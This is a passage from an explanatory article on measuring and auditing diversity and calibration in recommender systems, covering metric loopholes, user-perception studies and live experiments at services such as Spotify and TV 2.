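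However, the toolkit's representation score measures how far a list diverges from the available articles, not from the editors' target, and the published comparison treats higher divergence as better. The lists that met the target scored 0.56, while much more lopsided lists got the top score of 0.74. The lopsided lists had a Gini coefficient across party groups of 0.85, compared with the target's 0.25. Editors who have set a target should measure the distance from it directly.

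### Who should set the target

If nobody chooses a standard, the engineers do so by default. Most of these tools compare a list with the pool, which amounts to adopting the participatory standard for viewpoints. Vrijenhoek argues that technical teams often lack the knowledge to make this choice alone. But they can't simply carry out other people's decisions either, because their technical choices affect the result. For example, replacing broad categories such as sport with narrower ones such as American football raised the average calibration score on the MSN data from about 0.6 to 0.8. Engineers also know which of an editor's wishes they can measure, and they may not be able to measure "a new perspective".

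Vrijenhoek and colleagues want the media organisation to choose its own model of democracy, after discussion among its editors, managers and engineers, because no model is inherently better than the others. This keeps political judgements with people who already make them daily, and lets different outlets serve different aims. But an outlet that depends on clicks has a reason to pick the liberal model, which its existing system probably satisfies. The 2020 paper also allows an outlet to replace equal representation with a balance of background and opinion pieces "for the sake of practicality". Editors may also fail to notice their own slant. If 90% of an outlet's articles favour the government, a list with the same mix gets a perfect score when compared with the outlet's own output. RADio\* suggests using outside standards instead, such as the parties' shares in government or the output of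 competitors and state-funded media. These are biased too, since a standard based on current office-holders leaves out movements that hold no seats.

The argument for having lawmakers set diversity targets is that everyone benefits from a well-informed public, while an outlet that diversifies alone may lose readers to its rivals. The Government of Canada's *Diversity by design* describes building public values into recommendation algorithms as increasingly important for digital democracies. But a government that fixed the shares of coverage for governing and opposition parties would be regulating coverage of itself. A legal quota would also need experimental evidence that it changes what people read or think. *Diversity in News Recommendations* (2020), a manifesto by researchers from several disciplines, found no fruitful way to apply broadcasting rules to news recommenders. It recommends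 that lawmakers fund research and create conditions in which several recommenders can coexist, so that no single target determines what everyone sees.

Lawmakers could also require outlets to publish their targets, labelling methods and results, while leaving the content and the mix of viewpoints to editors. Outsiders could then check whether an outlet that promises equal space for all parties provides it. Outlets could still choose undemanding targets, but readers would be able to see them.

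## Checking whether a better score means a better list

A service may meet its published target and still produce poor lists. A re-ranker picks whichever items raise the score, and the easiest way to raise it may do nothing for the user. The new lists may contain near-duplicates, rely on films that each count towards several categories, put the added items where few people look, or help most users while making others worse off. Researchers have measured near-duplicates and uneven effects across users in experiments. The examples of category labels and placement are constructed, so they show what the formulas allow, not how often these problems occur.

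### Near-duplicates

Suppose we place films on a scale from 0 (gentle) to 1 (violent), and the distance between two films is the gap between their positions. Four films spread evenly, at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, have an average pairwise distance of 0.556. Two nearly identical romances at 0 and two nearly identical war films at 1 have an average of 0.667, because four of the six pairs are a full unit apart. The list with two sets of near-duplicates therefore has the higher intra-list diversity (ILD).

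This happens because ILD gives every pair the same weight. Moving the film at 1/3 down to 0 brings it closer to one film but further from two others, so the average rises even though it now duplicates another film. Maximising ILD tends to push items to the extremes and leave the middle empty.

Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion*, tested how much this matters with 3,000 films from MovieLens and 720 magazines sold on Amazon. They measured distance either by genre or category labels or by vectors learned from users' behaviour. For every list length from 2 to 128, they built one list greedily for ILD and another for dispersion, which is the smallest distance between any two items. They then scored each list on the other's measure. Here "attainable" means the score of the list built for that measure, and the figures are averages over all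 lengths:

| Items and distance | Attainable dispersion reached by ILD lists | Attainable ILD reached by dispersion lists | Attainable ILD reached by random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, learned vectors | 42% | 94% | 35% |
| Films, genres | 15% | 96% | 88% |
| Magazines, learned vectors | 21% | 98% | 14% |
| Magazines, categories | 38% | 98% | 97% |

The lists built for ILD never reached half of the attainable dispersion, while those built for dispersion got nearly all of the attainable ILD. The last column shows that magazines picked at random had 97% of the attainable ILD by category, so a high score on that measure is weak evidence that a list is diverse.

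These lists were compiled without regard to relevance, and many were much longer than a typical row of recommendations. Ohsaka and Togashi found near-identical films in a list of 34 built with learned vectors, and films with identical genres in a list of 23. A list of ten may have fewer duplicates or none, so a designer should check lists of the length that users will see.

Their remedy, Gaussian ILD, averages a transformed distance:

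√(2 − 2 exp(−d² / 2σ²))

This rises quickly when two items are close and then levels off, so moving apart two items that are already far apart adds little. The bandwidth σ sets where the levelling-off starts. With a large σ, the measure ranks lists as ILD does, and with a very small one it ranks them as dispersion does. The four-film lists show the change:

| Positions | ILD | Gaussian ILD, σ = 1 | Gaussian ILD, σ = 0.3 |
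|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 1.17 |

Ohsaka and Togashi recalculate σ at each step from the median distance among the items in the list. For films represented by learned vectors, the resulting lists had 97% of the attainable ILD and 82% of the attainable dispersion, which is a good compromise.

The same adjustment makes the score useless for comparing finished lists, because each list gets its own σ. The evenly spread films score 1.20. If we squeeze them into a tenth of the scale, at 0, 0.033, 0.067 and 0.1, the median distance and σ both shrink tenfold and the score is still 1.20. Four very similar films would tie with four that span the whole scale. In the experiments, random lists scored between 81% and 99% as high as lists built for Gaussian ILD on most of the data, and scored higher than them on one artificial dataset. Using a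 single σ for all lists would allow comparisons, but which list scores higher could depend on the value chosen, as it does in the table.

To check a finished list, a designer can use the average distance from each item to its nearest neighbour. This average is 0 for the list with duplicates, 0.33 for the evenly spread list and 0.03 for the squeezed one. Unlike dispersion, it doesn't drop to zero just because one pair of films has the same labels.

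### Labels that count towards two categories

Calibration usually divides a film equally among its genres. If a viewer has watched 50 pure romances and 50 pure action films, the target is 50:50. Ten films each labelled both romance and action count as five romances and five action films, so the list's KL divergence from the target is zero. Yet the list contains no pure romances or pure action films, the only kinds the viewer has watched. For the viewer with a 70:30 history, six of these hybrids and four pure romances would also match the target exactly, with no pure action films.

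A list can also meet a calibration target without including the kind of film the user watches. Someone who has watched only romantic thrillers has a target of half romance and half thriller, which five plain romances and five plain thrillers would meet.

Steck argued for calibration because a person wants romance on some evenings and action on others. A list of hybrids may suit neither evening, although some viewers who like both genres will enjoy the mixture. One test is to treat each combination of labels as a separate category. The first viewer's history is then half "romance only" and half "action only", while the list is entirely "romance and action", so the total variation between them rises from 0 to its maximum of 1. In a catalogue with many labels, most combinations will be rare, so it is easier to count the films for which a genre is the only or main label. Computing ILD from genre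 labels would also expose the ten hybrids, because films with identical labels score 0.

This loophole gives providers a reason to mislabel their work. If a system reserves places for action films, a studio can compete for them by adding "action" to a romance's labels. The risk is plausible, since website owners have long stuffed pages with keywords to rise in search results. However, the failures that Ohsaka and Togashi measured arose without anyone trying to exploit the system. Neither their experiments nor the user studies of diversity and calibration tested for gaming by providers, so they don't show how common it is.

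### Variety at the bottom of the list

A list of seven romances followed by three action films matches a 70:30 target exactly if every position counts equally. Under the usual logarithmic discount, the action films get only about 20% of the attention, and the list's KL divergence is 0.028. That is about the same as for a list of eight romances and two action films when every position counts equally.

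The result is much worse if attention falls faster. If each rank gets half the attention of the one above, the three action films get 0.7% of it between them. The divergence is then 0.78, not far from the 1.13 of a list with no action films. On a phone that shows five films before the user scrolls, many viewers would never see the action films.

Designers can cause this without meaning to, for example by following Steck's suggestion to calibrate more strongly further down the list. To check for it, they can recompute the score using the service's own estimates of how much attention each position gets, and then again using only the items people see without scrolling. If the score gets much worse, they can move the added items up.

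### Averages that hide users who lose out

Suppose calibration reduces the divergence from 0.30 to 0.10 for 80 users and raises it from 0.10 to 0.40 for another 20. The average improves by 38%, from 0.26 to 0.16, although a fifth of the users get lists with four times the divergence they had before.

Those numbers are invented, but Ohsaka and Togashi measured a milder version of the problem. They made lists of 50 films for about 2,800 MovieLens users, some with dispersion as the added objective and some with Gaussian ILD, and tuned the trade-off weights to give the two methods similar averages. Accuracy (nDCG) was 0.457 with dispersion and 0.445 with Gaussian ILD, and ILD was about 87% of the attainable level with both. But ILD varied more from user to user with dispersion (standard deviation 0.051) than with Gaussian ILD (0.038).

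The likely cause is that once a list contains two items with a distance of zero, its dispersion is zero and no later choice can raise it. The re-ranker then fills the remaining places by relevance alone. Users whose lists reached this point early got little diversification, and the average did not show this.

A designer should compute the change for each user, then report the share of users who are worse off and the average change among the worst-affected tenth. It also helps to report results separately for new and long-standing users, and for users with narrow and broad histories, because a method can consistently fail one of these groups.

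### Whether people notice that a list is more varied

A list can pass all these checks and still look no more varied to the person using it. Jesse, Bauer and Jannach, in *Intra-List Similarity and Human Diversity Perceptions of Recommendations*, ran four online studies to find out when the usual metric matches people's impressions. They analysed answers from 531 people, each of whom saw three lists of seven films or seven recipes and rated each list's diversity on a five-point scale.

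The researchers generated recommendations for ten randomly chosen users and picked the lists with the lowest, middle and highest intra-list similarity. They did this with two distances for films and two for recipes. The average diversity ratings were:

| Items and distance | People | Low similarity | Medium similarity | High similarity | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, learned vectors | 223 | 4.05 | 4.12 | 3.17 | Yes |
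| Films, genres | 55 | 4.09 | 4.11 | 3.82 | No |
| Recipes, learned vectors | 195 | 4.31 | 4.16 | 4.22 | No |
| Recipes, ingredients and instructions | 58 | 4.02 | 4.03 | 3.46 | Yes |

When films were compared by learned vectors, Jesse and colleagues also found that intra-list similarity had a rank correlation of −0.39 with perceived diversity and 0.44 with perceived similarity. These correlations are moderate and are probably due in part to a deliberately repetitive list of Batman films. That list was one of nine in the study and had a diversity rating of only 2.37. For the other three versions of the metric, the researchers tested whether ratings differed between lists instead of giving correlations.

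Learned vectors worked for films but not for recipes. In the recipe study, people recognised a hand-picked list of muffins as repetitive, but did not distinguish between the three ordinary lists in their ratings. A designer therefore can't assume a metric validated on one kind of item will work on another.

The failure of the genre metric is less certain. Ratings did fall, by 0.27 points, from the list with the lowest similarity to the list with the highest. If the ratings were independent, reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 125 ratings of each list, but the study had 55. It also used only one list for each level of similarity, so the particular films may have affected the result. When asked what made films similar, participants mentioned genre most often (28% of coded answers), followed by plot (15%). Jesse and colleagues suggest combining the two, since genre labels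 alone may miss much of what people consider when judging similarity.

Even where the metric worked, people noticed only the most repetitive list and rated the low- and medium-similarity lists almost the same. In the book survey by Ziegler and colleagues, the perceived range of interests similarly levelled off as lists became more varied. Removing obvious repetition may help users much more than raising the score of a list that already looks varied.

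Jesse and colleagues also rearranged some lists to put similar items next to each other or far apart, which made no detectable difference to perceived diversity. But participants had to consider all seven items, whereas someone scrolling through a feed may never reach the seventh, so placement may still matter in practice.

Larger changes are easier to notice. In *Quantitative User Perceptions of Music Recommendation List Diversity*, Robinson and Brown (2021) gave 92 Last.fm users personal lists of ten tracks with 30-second previews. For the diversified lists, they took the top 1,000 recommendations and chose tracks as different from one another as possible, ignoring their order of relevance. In a second version, they first removed tracks from genres that were absent or too rare in the listener's history. Listeners recognised all the diversified lists as more diverse than the originals.

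The genre filter did not significantly reduce perceived diversity. Listeners were at least as satisfied with the filtered lists as with the originals, although they rated the individual tracks lower. This supports varying recommendations within a person's tastes, at least for music.

Robinson and Brown found that accuracy scores could also be misleading. Of the two recommendation models they used, the neural network had the better nDCG on stored data (0.349, compared with 0.325 for the older method), but listeners preferred the older method's recommendations.

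### Whether people notice calibration

Studies of calibrated lists disagree about what users notice, partly because the researchers compared different things. In the largest study, *User Perception of Fairness-Calibrated Recommendations*, Alves, Jannach and colleagues (2024) asked 500 people to rate at least seven films and then choose one from a list of recommendations. Some lists came from a standard recommender. For others, the researchers used Steck's method to match either the popularity or the production budgets of the films the person had rated, which brought in less popular or lower-budget films.

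People chose these added films roughly in proportion to how many the system had introduced, and their ratings of the recommendations' quality did not fall. But they did not consider the calibrated lists fairer unless a message explained what the system was doing. Fairness ratings given with the message are weak evidence about the lists themselves, because an explanation alone can change people's opinion of a list. Participants also had different ideas of what "fair" meant.

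The study's design may have made calibration look easier than it would be on a real service. Alves and colleagues showed people only films of medium or low popularity when collecting their tastes, although participants could search for others. The resulting profiles probably contained fewer popular films than an ordinary viewing history, so the system had more room to recommend obscure ones.

Lesota, Escobedo and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Versus Perceived Popularity Miscalibration in Recommender Systems*, found that people can notice how popular recommended tracks are. They showed 56 Last.fm users five lists of ten tracks, each from a different algorithm, and asked whether each list contained a lot of popular items. Average agreement on a five-point scale ranged from 2.09 for an algorithm designed to recommend the least popular tracks in the user's favourite genres to 4.30 for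 a neural network. The study did not test calibrated re-ranking, and the gaps between some of these algorithms are larger than a moderate re-ranking would produce.

Lesota and colleagues then compared people's answers with the Jensen-Shannon measure of popularity miscalibration, using the 35 participants who knew enough of the tracks:

| What people reported | Correlation with measured miscalibration |
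|---|---|
| The list has a lot of popular items | 0.44 |
| Number of tracks too popular or too unpopular for them | 0.32 |
| The list has a lot of unpopular items | −0.10 (not significant) |
| The list matches their preferences | 0.03 (not significant) |

The metric therefore detected fairly well when a list had too many hits, but not when it had too many obscure tracks. It was also almost unrelated to whether people thought the list suited them, so a platform could halve its popularity miscalibration without making its lists more appealing.

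Other researchers have found weaker effects on perception. Lesota and colleagues cite a study of 170 people by Ferwerda and colleagues, in which participants rarely noticed popularity bias in music recommendations. Ungruh and colleagues tested two ways of reducing popularity bias with 40 Spotify users, who listened to recommendations and chose tracks for a playlist. The 2025 survey *Calibrated Recommendations* reports that satisfaction did not change significantly and that users noticed a difference in popularity with only one of the two methods. That method promoted less popular tracks to benefit artists. It made the lists less familiar, which gave some listeners a sense of discovery.

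The two studies set different tasks, so their findings conflict less than they first appear to. Lesota's participants compared very different algorithms and answered a direct question about popularity, while Alves's participants each saw one list and had to judge its fairness, which a single list can't fully show. Users may well not notice a re-ranker that replaces only two or three items. The survey also describes a preliminary study by Starychfojtu and Peska in which 32 people rated recipes suggested for a shopping basket. Participants preferred calibrated suggestions and diversified suggestions to ones chosen only for similarity. They liked the calibrated ones slightly more than the diversified ones, but the calibrated version also used a more sophisticated algorithm.

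### When a group's choices become more varied but individuals' choices do not

Measuring choices instead of lists avoids some of these problems but adds another, because a group's choices can become more varied without any individual choosing more widely. The experiment in *How Personal Characteristics Shape User Exploration of Diverse Movie Recommendations* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this distinction matters. Its 100 participants each received a list of twelve films, six from genres they liked and six from other genres. Half discussed the list with one chatbot that closely matched their profile. The other half discussed it with three chatbots, each resembling them in only one respect: age and gender, taste in films, or personality. Both groups' films were chosen the same way, so the experiment tested whether different explanations would lead people to choose more widely.

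The entropy of the genres that people added to their watchlists was 0.76 with one chatbot and 0.92 with three, a statistically significant difference. But when the researchers calculated entropy and ILD from each person's own selections, they found no significant difference between the groups. Perceived diversity was also similar, at 3.88 and 3.97 on a five-point scale.

It isn't entirely clear what increased. Zhou and colleagues describe the first measure as the variety in the group's combined selections, yet they also report its standard deviation across participants and relate it to each person's age and experience with AI. The individual measures were almost unrelated to it, with correlations of at most 0.15. The study therefore offers little support for the idea that several chatbots make a person's choices more varied.

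Participants rated the recommendations as more novel with three chatbots (4.09 compared with 3.72). The difference was significant in a regression that included personality and other characteristics, but a simple comparison of the two averages would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold, so the effect needs testing in a larger study.

### An audit in five steps

A designer can look for these problems by running the easiest checks first, beginning with those that need no participants. Suppose a new re-ranker has raised ILD by genre from 0.60 to 0.75.

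1. **Inspect the lists.** Read about fifty pairs of lists from before and after the change. Choose half at random and half from the users whose scores rose most, because loopholes are likeliest there. Look for near-duplicates, odd labels and films that belong to several genres at once. For news, an editor should check whether the labelled viewpoints are really in the articles.

2. **Swap the distance.** Recompute diversity with information that the re-ranker did not use, such as plot summaries instead of genres. If ILD by plot has only moved from 0.50 to 0.51, the films may differ mainly in their labels. Score some random lists as well. If they get 0.74 by genre, the new system's 0.75 is unimpressive. For calibration, the equivalent is to change the categories, for example by counting each combination of genres separately.

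3. **Weight by rank.** Repeat the calculation with the attention that each position receives on the service, then with only the items on the first screen. A gain that disappears on the first screen will reach few users.

4. **Use a metric that the system did not optimise.** For a system trained on ILD, this could be the average distance to the nearest neighbour. For a calibrated system, it could be the variety among the films within each genre. Replacing KL divergence with Jensen-Shannon divergence on the same labels is a poor check, because errors in the labels affect both. Compute the results for each user, and find out who is worse off before looking at the average.

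5. **Ask users.** Show people the old and new lists in random order without saying which is which, and ask separately how varied each list is and how satisfied they are with it. The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. About 65 ratings per version are enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation reliably, but a difference half as large needs about 250. Current evidence suggests that language-model judges are too weak to replace these participants.

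A failure at the last step matters more for some purposes than others. A change meant to relieve boredom has probably failed if nobody notices it. But a change meant to give lesser-known creators a chance can succeed unnoticed, as it did in the study by Alves and colleagues, where participants chose the added films without finding the lists any fairer.

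## Testing whether people consume more widely

A list of recommendations can pass such an audit without changing what anyone watches or reads. Researchers distinguish exposure diversity, the variety in what a service shows people, from consumption diversity, the variety in what they choose. Teams need an experiment to find out whether raising exposure diversity also raises consumption diversity. Few have published one, and several of those measured little beyond clicks.

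### From being shown something to looking for it

Suppose a film service adds three documentaries to the ten films it recommends to someone who watches mostly romances. She may not scroll far enough along the row to see them. She may see them and pick a romance anyway, or start a documentary and give up after five minutes. Or she may finish one and enjoy it but never look for another, in which case her viewing goes back to romances as soon as the service stops adding documentaries.

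To tell these outcomes apart, the service has to record which films appeared on her screen, which she clicked, how much of each she watched, and what she later found through search or her own library. Clicks are the easiest of these to collect, but they can mislead. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) warns that a higher click-through rate, the share of displayed recommendations that people click, often overstates a system's value. Some algorithms in its review raised people's interest in items without increasing downloads.

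### What a sound test needs

The service should randomly assign people to the old or new recommendations and keep them in the same group throughout. Comparing people who click varied items with people who don't would mostly measure existing differences in taste.

The test should also count what people consume outside the list it changed. If a row that had no documentaries becomes half documentaries, a viewer who picks from it at random will choose a documentary about half the time. But she may already have been finding documentaries through search and may now search for them less, so only her total viewing shows whether her range has changed.

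The range of what people watch also depends on how much they watch. Someone who watches twenty films will usually cover more genres than someone who watches five, so a change that increases viewing can appear to broaden taste. Comparing the same number of plays for each person, such as the first ten, reduces this problem.

Finally, the test should run long enough for the novelty to wear off, and measurement should continue after both groups return to the same recommendations. If the difference between the groups then disappears, the new list changed what people chose from it but not their habits.

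### Personalised podcasts at Spotify

A large Spotify experiment met most of these conditions, although it tested personalisation rather than a diversity objective. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) studied 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, each user had a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the home page. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts using each user's music listening and demographic details. The other group got the ten podcasts most popular with people of the same gender, age band and country.

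Personalisation raised the number of podcasts streamed per user by 28.9%, from 0.077 to 0.099. The increase came from people who would otherwise have streamed none.

Individual listeners in the personalised group had a narrower range. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, the entropy of the categories each listened to was 11.5% lower in that group. The paper's main table prints this difference with a plus sign, but its size is consistent with a fall from about 0.62 to 0.55, using natural logarithms. For someone who listens to two categories, that is like moving from a 69:31 split to a 76:24 split.

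This comparison is not strictly causal, because personalisation also changed who listened. The new listeners may have had narrower tastes than those who would have listened anyway. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast in either group, and again found a fall of 0.07. That estimate assumes that age, gender and account age are enough to identify these people statistically.

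The result can reverse depending on which users are included. When Holtz and colleagues averaged over all users and counted non-listeners as zero, entropy was 21% higher with personalisation because more people were listening.

Category tags may explain part of the narrowing. The analysis divided each stream evenly among the podcast's tags, so a listener whose only podcast has two tags gets an entropy of 0.69, and one whose only podcast has a single tag gets 0. Holtz and colleagues could not determine how much of the narrowing came from the personalised podcasts having fewer tags.

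Meanwhile, listeners became less like each other. A measure of how far each person's mix of categories was from the average mix rose 6%, from 0.710 to 0.753. Streams also spread more evenly across the 1,000 most popular podcasts, with the Gini coefficient falling from 0.692 to 0.642. Smaller podcasts therefore gained listeners even though individuals listened more narrowly.

Holtz and colleagues also looked at listening that began elsewhere in the app:

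| Effect of personalisation | From the home page | Elsewhere in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Podcasts streamed per user | +55.8% | +10.5% |
| Entropy among listeners | −17.7% | −3.3% |
| Differences between listeners | +14.0% | No significant change |

They suggest that recommendations may affect what people seek out on their own. A simpler explanation is that the shelf disappeared once a user streamed or followed a podcast, so people who wanted the next episode often had to reach it another way.

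After the test, the effects shrank quickly and some disappeared, so two weeks of personalised recommendations do not seem to have formed lasting habits. Holtz and colleagues followed users until mid-July, but Spotify gave everyone the personalised shelf in late May, so the comparison between people with different recent experiences covers only the first few weeks.

Other experiments have had different results. Holtz and colleagues describe one by Claussen and others in which personalisation narrowed people's news reading, even in parts of the site that weren't personalised. In another, by Lee and Hosanagar, a shop's recommender left individual variety unchanged or raised it, but reduced variety across all customers. Lee and Hosanagar measured variety in products rather than categories. They also tested the introduction of a recommender, whereas Spotify's control group already had recommendations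 based on popularity.

### Calibration on live services

In *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation*, Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues (2023) tested calibration with the Norwegian broadcaster TV 2. They re-ranked film recommendations on its streaming service to match the popularity of the films each user had watched, with a trade-off weight of 0.9. Half of the users kept the existing recommendations. Each group had more than 10,000 people, and the test ran for almost four months.

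The first version changed little of what viewers saw. The re-ranker mostly replaced films near the end of a list of ten, but people could see only six to eight films without scrolling, or three to five on a phone, and too few scrolled. The team therefore re-ranked only the first five. They had also followed the usual practice of counting the top 20% of films as popular. This made most users look like fans of hits, so fewer than 30% of the test group got a different list. The team lowered the threshold to 5% and later to 2.5%. In the last period, they inserted less popular films at random, regardless of relevance.

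| Period | Version | Click-through, existing | Click-through, re-ranked | Change | Different films watched, existing | Different films watched, re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 December to 19 January | Top 5% count as hits | 24.87% | 25.18% | +1.25% | 2,545 | 2,884 |
| 19 January to 23 February | Top 2.5% count as hits | 18.91% | 18.12% | −4.18% | 2,540 | 2,954 |
| 1 to 29 March | Random replacements | 22.59% | 23.10% | +2.25% | 2,492 | 2,960 |

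Klimashevskaia and colleagues conclude that calibration can reduce popularity bias without reducing engagement, but only the results from the first period support this. They call the results of both periods marginally significant using one-sided tests, and neither would be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level. However, the paper also gives a standard error of 0.16 percentage points for the second period. If that is the standard error of the difference, the fall of 0.79 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that the effect on clicks depends on the threshold.

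Random replacements did at least as well as calibrated ones. The researchers note that people may have clicked out of curiosity about unfamiliar titles, and that curiosity could fade.

The viewing figures are more encouraging. The re-ranked group watched 13% to 19% more distinct films, although its recommendations showed fewer distinct films overall. In the first period it watched 2,884 films but saw only 2,682 in the recommendations, so the count must include some viewing from elsewhere on the service. But these are group totals, which could rise without any individual watching more widely. They also depend on group size, which TV 2 did not disclose.

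Spotify's live test of its calibrated home page has a similar gap, because the figures below don't measure how widely each user listened. Feijer and colleagues compared a system that predicts the best mix of podcasts and music for each user with one that matches the mix to the user's past 90 days. With the predicted mix, the share of displayed podcasts that led to a stream was 36.6% higher, and the share for all content was 3.93% higher. Total minutes streamed rose by 1.28%, and the share of users who started a stream from the home page rose by 1.54%.

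These gains suggest that the new system offers podcasts at better moments, but people may not be listening to more of them. The first figure would also rise by 36.6% if the system showed 27% fewer podcasts and podcast streams stayed the same. The paper's table of live results omits podcast streams and the range of each person's listening, and the paper does not give the test's length or number of participants. Both groups had calibrated pages, so the test also can't show how calibration compares with ordinary ranking.

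### Domestic and world news in a daily newsletter

A news experiment came closer to testing whether changing what individuals are shown changes what they read. It used POPROX, a research platform that emails American readers a daily selection of Associated Press articles. Sun, Zent and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Domestic and Global Perspectives*, randomly divided 120 readers into three groups of 40 for five weeks, from 18 May to 22 June 2025.

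Each reader in the first group got ten main articles that matched the mix of topics they had clicked before. The second group's articles also had to match the balance of domestic and world news in AP's output that day, a target that was the same for every reader. This balance had a weight of 0.6, the topic mix 0.25 and the reader's predicted preferences 0.15. The third group's articles were chosen in the same way as the second's, but a language model rewrote the headlines and summaries of those that topic calibration alone would not have picked.

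The model rewrote articles to show readers why an unfamiliar story might matter to them. It linked an article to one the reader had clicked if the two were similar enough. For example, it connected Google's trial over its search monopoly in the United States with an earlier story about a European fine. Otherwise it emphasised one of the reader's favourite topics. In a pilot, the model had presented a report of a woman's death and a change of leadership at 7-Eleven as two stories of "determination", so the researchers raised the similarity required for a link. As a result, only 10% of the third group's articles were linked to an earlier story. Another 32% got a topic-based rewrite, and the rest kept their original text.

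Calibration for domestic and world news brought the newsletters much closer to AP's balance, cutting the KL divergence by about 97% in the second group and 92% in the third. The divergence between clicked articles and AP's output fell almost as much. It was about 0.10 in the first group, 93% lower in the second and 92% lower in the third. If AP's output were half domestic and half world news, this would be like going from a 71:29 split in clicks to 56:44. Rewriting the headlines did not measurably broaden people's reading further.

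This is good evidence that readers did not skip the added articles, but weaker evidence that their preferences changed, because all the clicks came from the newsletter the researchers had altered. A reader who was equally likely to click any article, whatever its subject, would show the same shift. The researchers had no record of what these people read on other sites.

The divergence in the first group's clicks also fell over time, by about 32% for each standard deviation in weeks. Sun and colleagues attribute this to readers naturally following the news cycle. But they calculated each score from all articles up to that point, and a mix based on two or three clicks is usually more lopsided than one based on thirty. The calculation may therefore explain some of the fall.

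Clicking did not decline significantly in either treated group. Readers in the first group had about a 4% chance of clicking a given article. The odds of a click were an estimated 50% higher with the added calibration, but even that difference was not statistically significant, so the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss or gain. Only 67 of the 120 readers clicked anything, and the analysis left out the others. Familiar topics had a stronger influence on clicks in the treated groups, so readers may have become more selective about topic while clicking a better balance of domestic and world news.

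Headline rewrites that linked an article to an earlier story were associated with 42% higher odds of a click, a result that was only just significant. But an article got such a rewrite because it resembled something the reader had already chosen, so it might have attracted more clicks with its original headline too. A fair test would keep the original headline on a randomly chosen half of these articles.

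Sun and colleagues suggest that calibrated news may shift readers' habits towards valuing a balanced selection. They base this on 94 voluntary surveys from 28 people. Agreement that variety in domestic and world news is important fell by about 14% in the first group and did not change in the others. In a group of seven respondents, one person changing their mind would account for that fall. They report the survey results as trends rather than statistical tests, and they did not follow readers after the experiment. The study therefore shows that people clicked on a more balanced selection while the newsletter provided it, but gives no evidence that they kept the habit.

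### A news feed two days later

Kasangu, Starke and Trattner (2025), in *More of the Same?*, tested what happens when a news feed departs from people's earlier choices. They recruited 200 people online and asked each to save at least five articles from a general feed. Two days later, 166 returned. One group saw a feed in which 70% of the articles were similar to what they had saved and 30% were new to their profile. The other group's feed had 30% similar articles and 70% new ones.

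Average clicks fell from 5.85 to 5.51 with the familiar feed and from 5.75 to 4.06 with the unfamiliar one. The paper calls the difference between these changes non-significant but gives a p-value of 0.045, which is just below the usual threshold, so the unfamiliar feed probably reduced clicks. Satisfaction with the chosen articles was no lower, at 4.34 out of 5 compared with 4.15 for the familiar feed, and that difference was not significant.

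Participants did not rate the unfamiliar feed as more diverse either (3.82 compared with 3.80). An article can differ from what a user has read before without differing from the other articles in the feed, so distance from a user's past reading is a poor measure of diversity within a feed.

Kasangu and colleagues also found that people's interest in twelve topics did not change, but participants gave their second ratings before they saw the experimental feed, so this result is little evidence about the effect of the feeds. To measure that effect, the researchers would have had to ask again afterwards, preferably weeks later.

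### Whether variety keeps people coming back

Companies have a commercial reason to encourage wider consumption if it makes customers stay. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues found a strong association between the two in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (2020). They represented songs as vectors learned from playlists and measured how close each user's songs were to that user's average. They compared people who played similar numbers of songs and checked who was still active a year later.

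Highly active subscribers with the narrowest listening left at a rate 3 percentage points above the average for all subscribers, while those with the broadest listening left at a rate 7 points below it. Among the least active subscribers, the rate was 30 points above average for those with the narrowest listening and 5 points above for those with the broadest. Among the most active users of the free version, those with very broad listening were 35 points more likely to start paying than those with very narrow listening.

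Variety may not be the reason users stay, because music lovers may both explore more and stay longer. Comparing users with equal activity doesn't fully control for love of music. Breadth of listening also seems to be a fairly stable trait, since users' scores in one month had a correlation of 0.56 with their scores a year later. Users whose listening became broader relied less on algorithmic playlists and more on their own collections, but it is unclear which change led to the other.

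Anderson and colleagues ran a one-week randomised test on 540,000 users of the free version, but they varied how playlists ranked songs, not how diverse the playlists were. Ranking by relevance instead of popularity raised streams by 26% among narrow listeners and 10% among broad ones. The test therefore shows which listeners gain most from relevance ranking, but it doesn't show whether more variety would make anyone stay.

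Randomised evidence on retention comes mainly from Google. The YouTube experiment by Wang and colleagues raised daily users by 0.05%, far less than the gaps between broad and narrow listeners at Spotify. The outcomes are not directly comparable, but the difference in size suggests that a re-ranker is unlikely to close those gaps.

Google has also tested exploration, which means showing people items whose appeal the system is unsure of. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, ran three experiments on a short-video platform with billions of users. In the first, they split users and videos into groups, as Kwai later did, and reserved places in one group's feed for new and little-watched videos. A video lost access to these places once it had enough positive responses, and only later responses counted in the results. The reserved places helped the platform find both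 minor and major hits. Over three months, 48% more videos passed 10,000 responses and 54% more passed 10 million.

The second experiment tested whether a larger supply of videos matters to users. For four weeks, the researchers hid a random share of all videos from one group. The number of daily users predicted to be satisfied fell, and the loss grew over time. Su and colleagues infer that exploration benefits users in the long run by enlarging the supply, though they expect the benefit to level off at some point. The inference is plausible, but hiding videos at random is not the exact reverse of promoting new ones.

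The third experiment, which ran for six weeks, is the most relevant to whether individuals consume more widely. In one group, the system ranked each video by a random draw from its range of plausible scores, so a video with an uncertain score sometimes rose to the top. The number of satisfied daily users increased steadily, and the number of topics each user responded to positively rose by 1.25%. But the feed also contained more recent videos, which users of this platform tend to prefer, and people who use a service more will come across more topics. The experiment shows that exploration helped retention, but not that wider interests were the reason.

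### Why short tests miss harm and benefit

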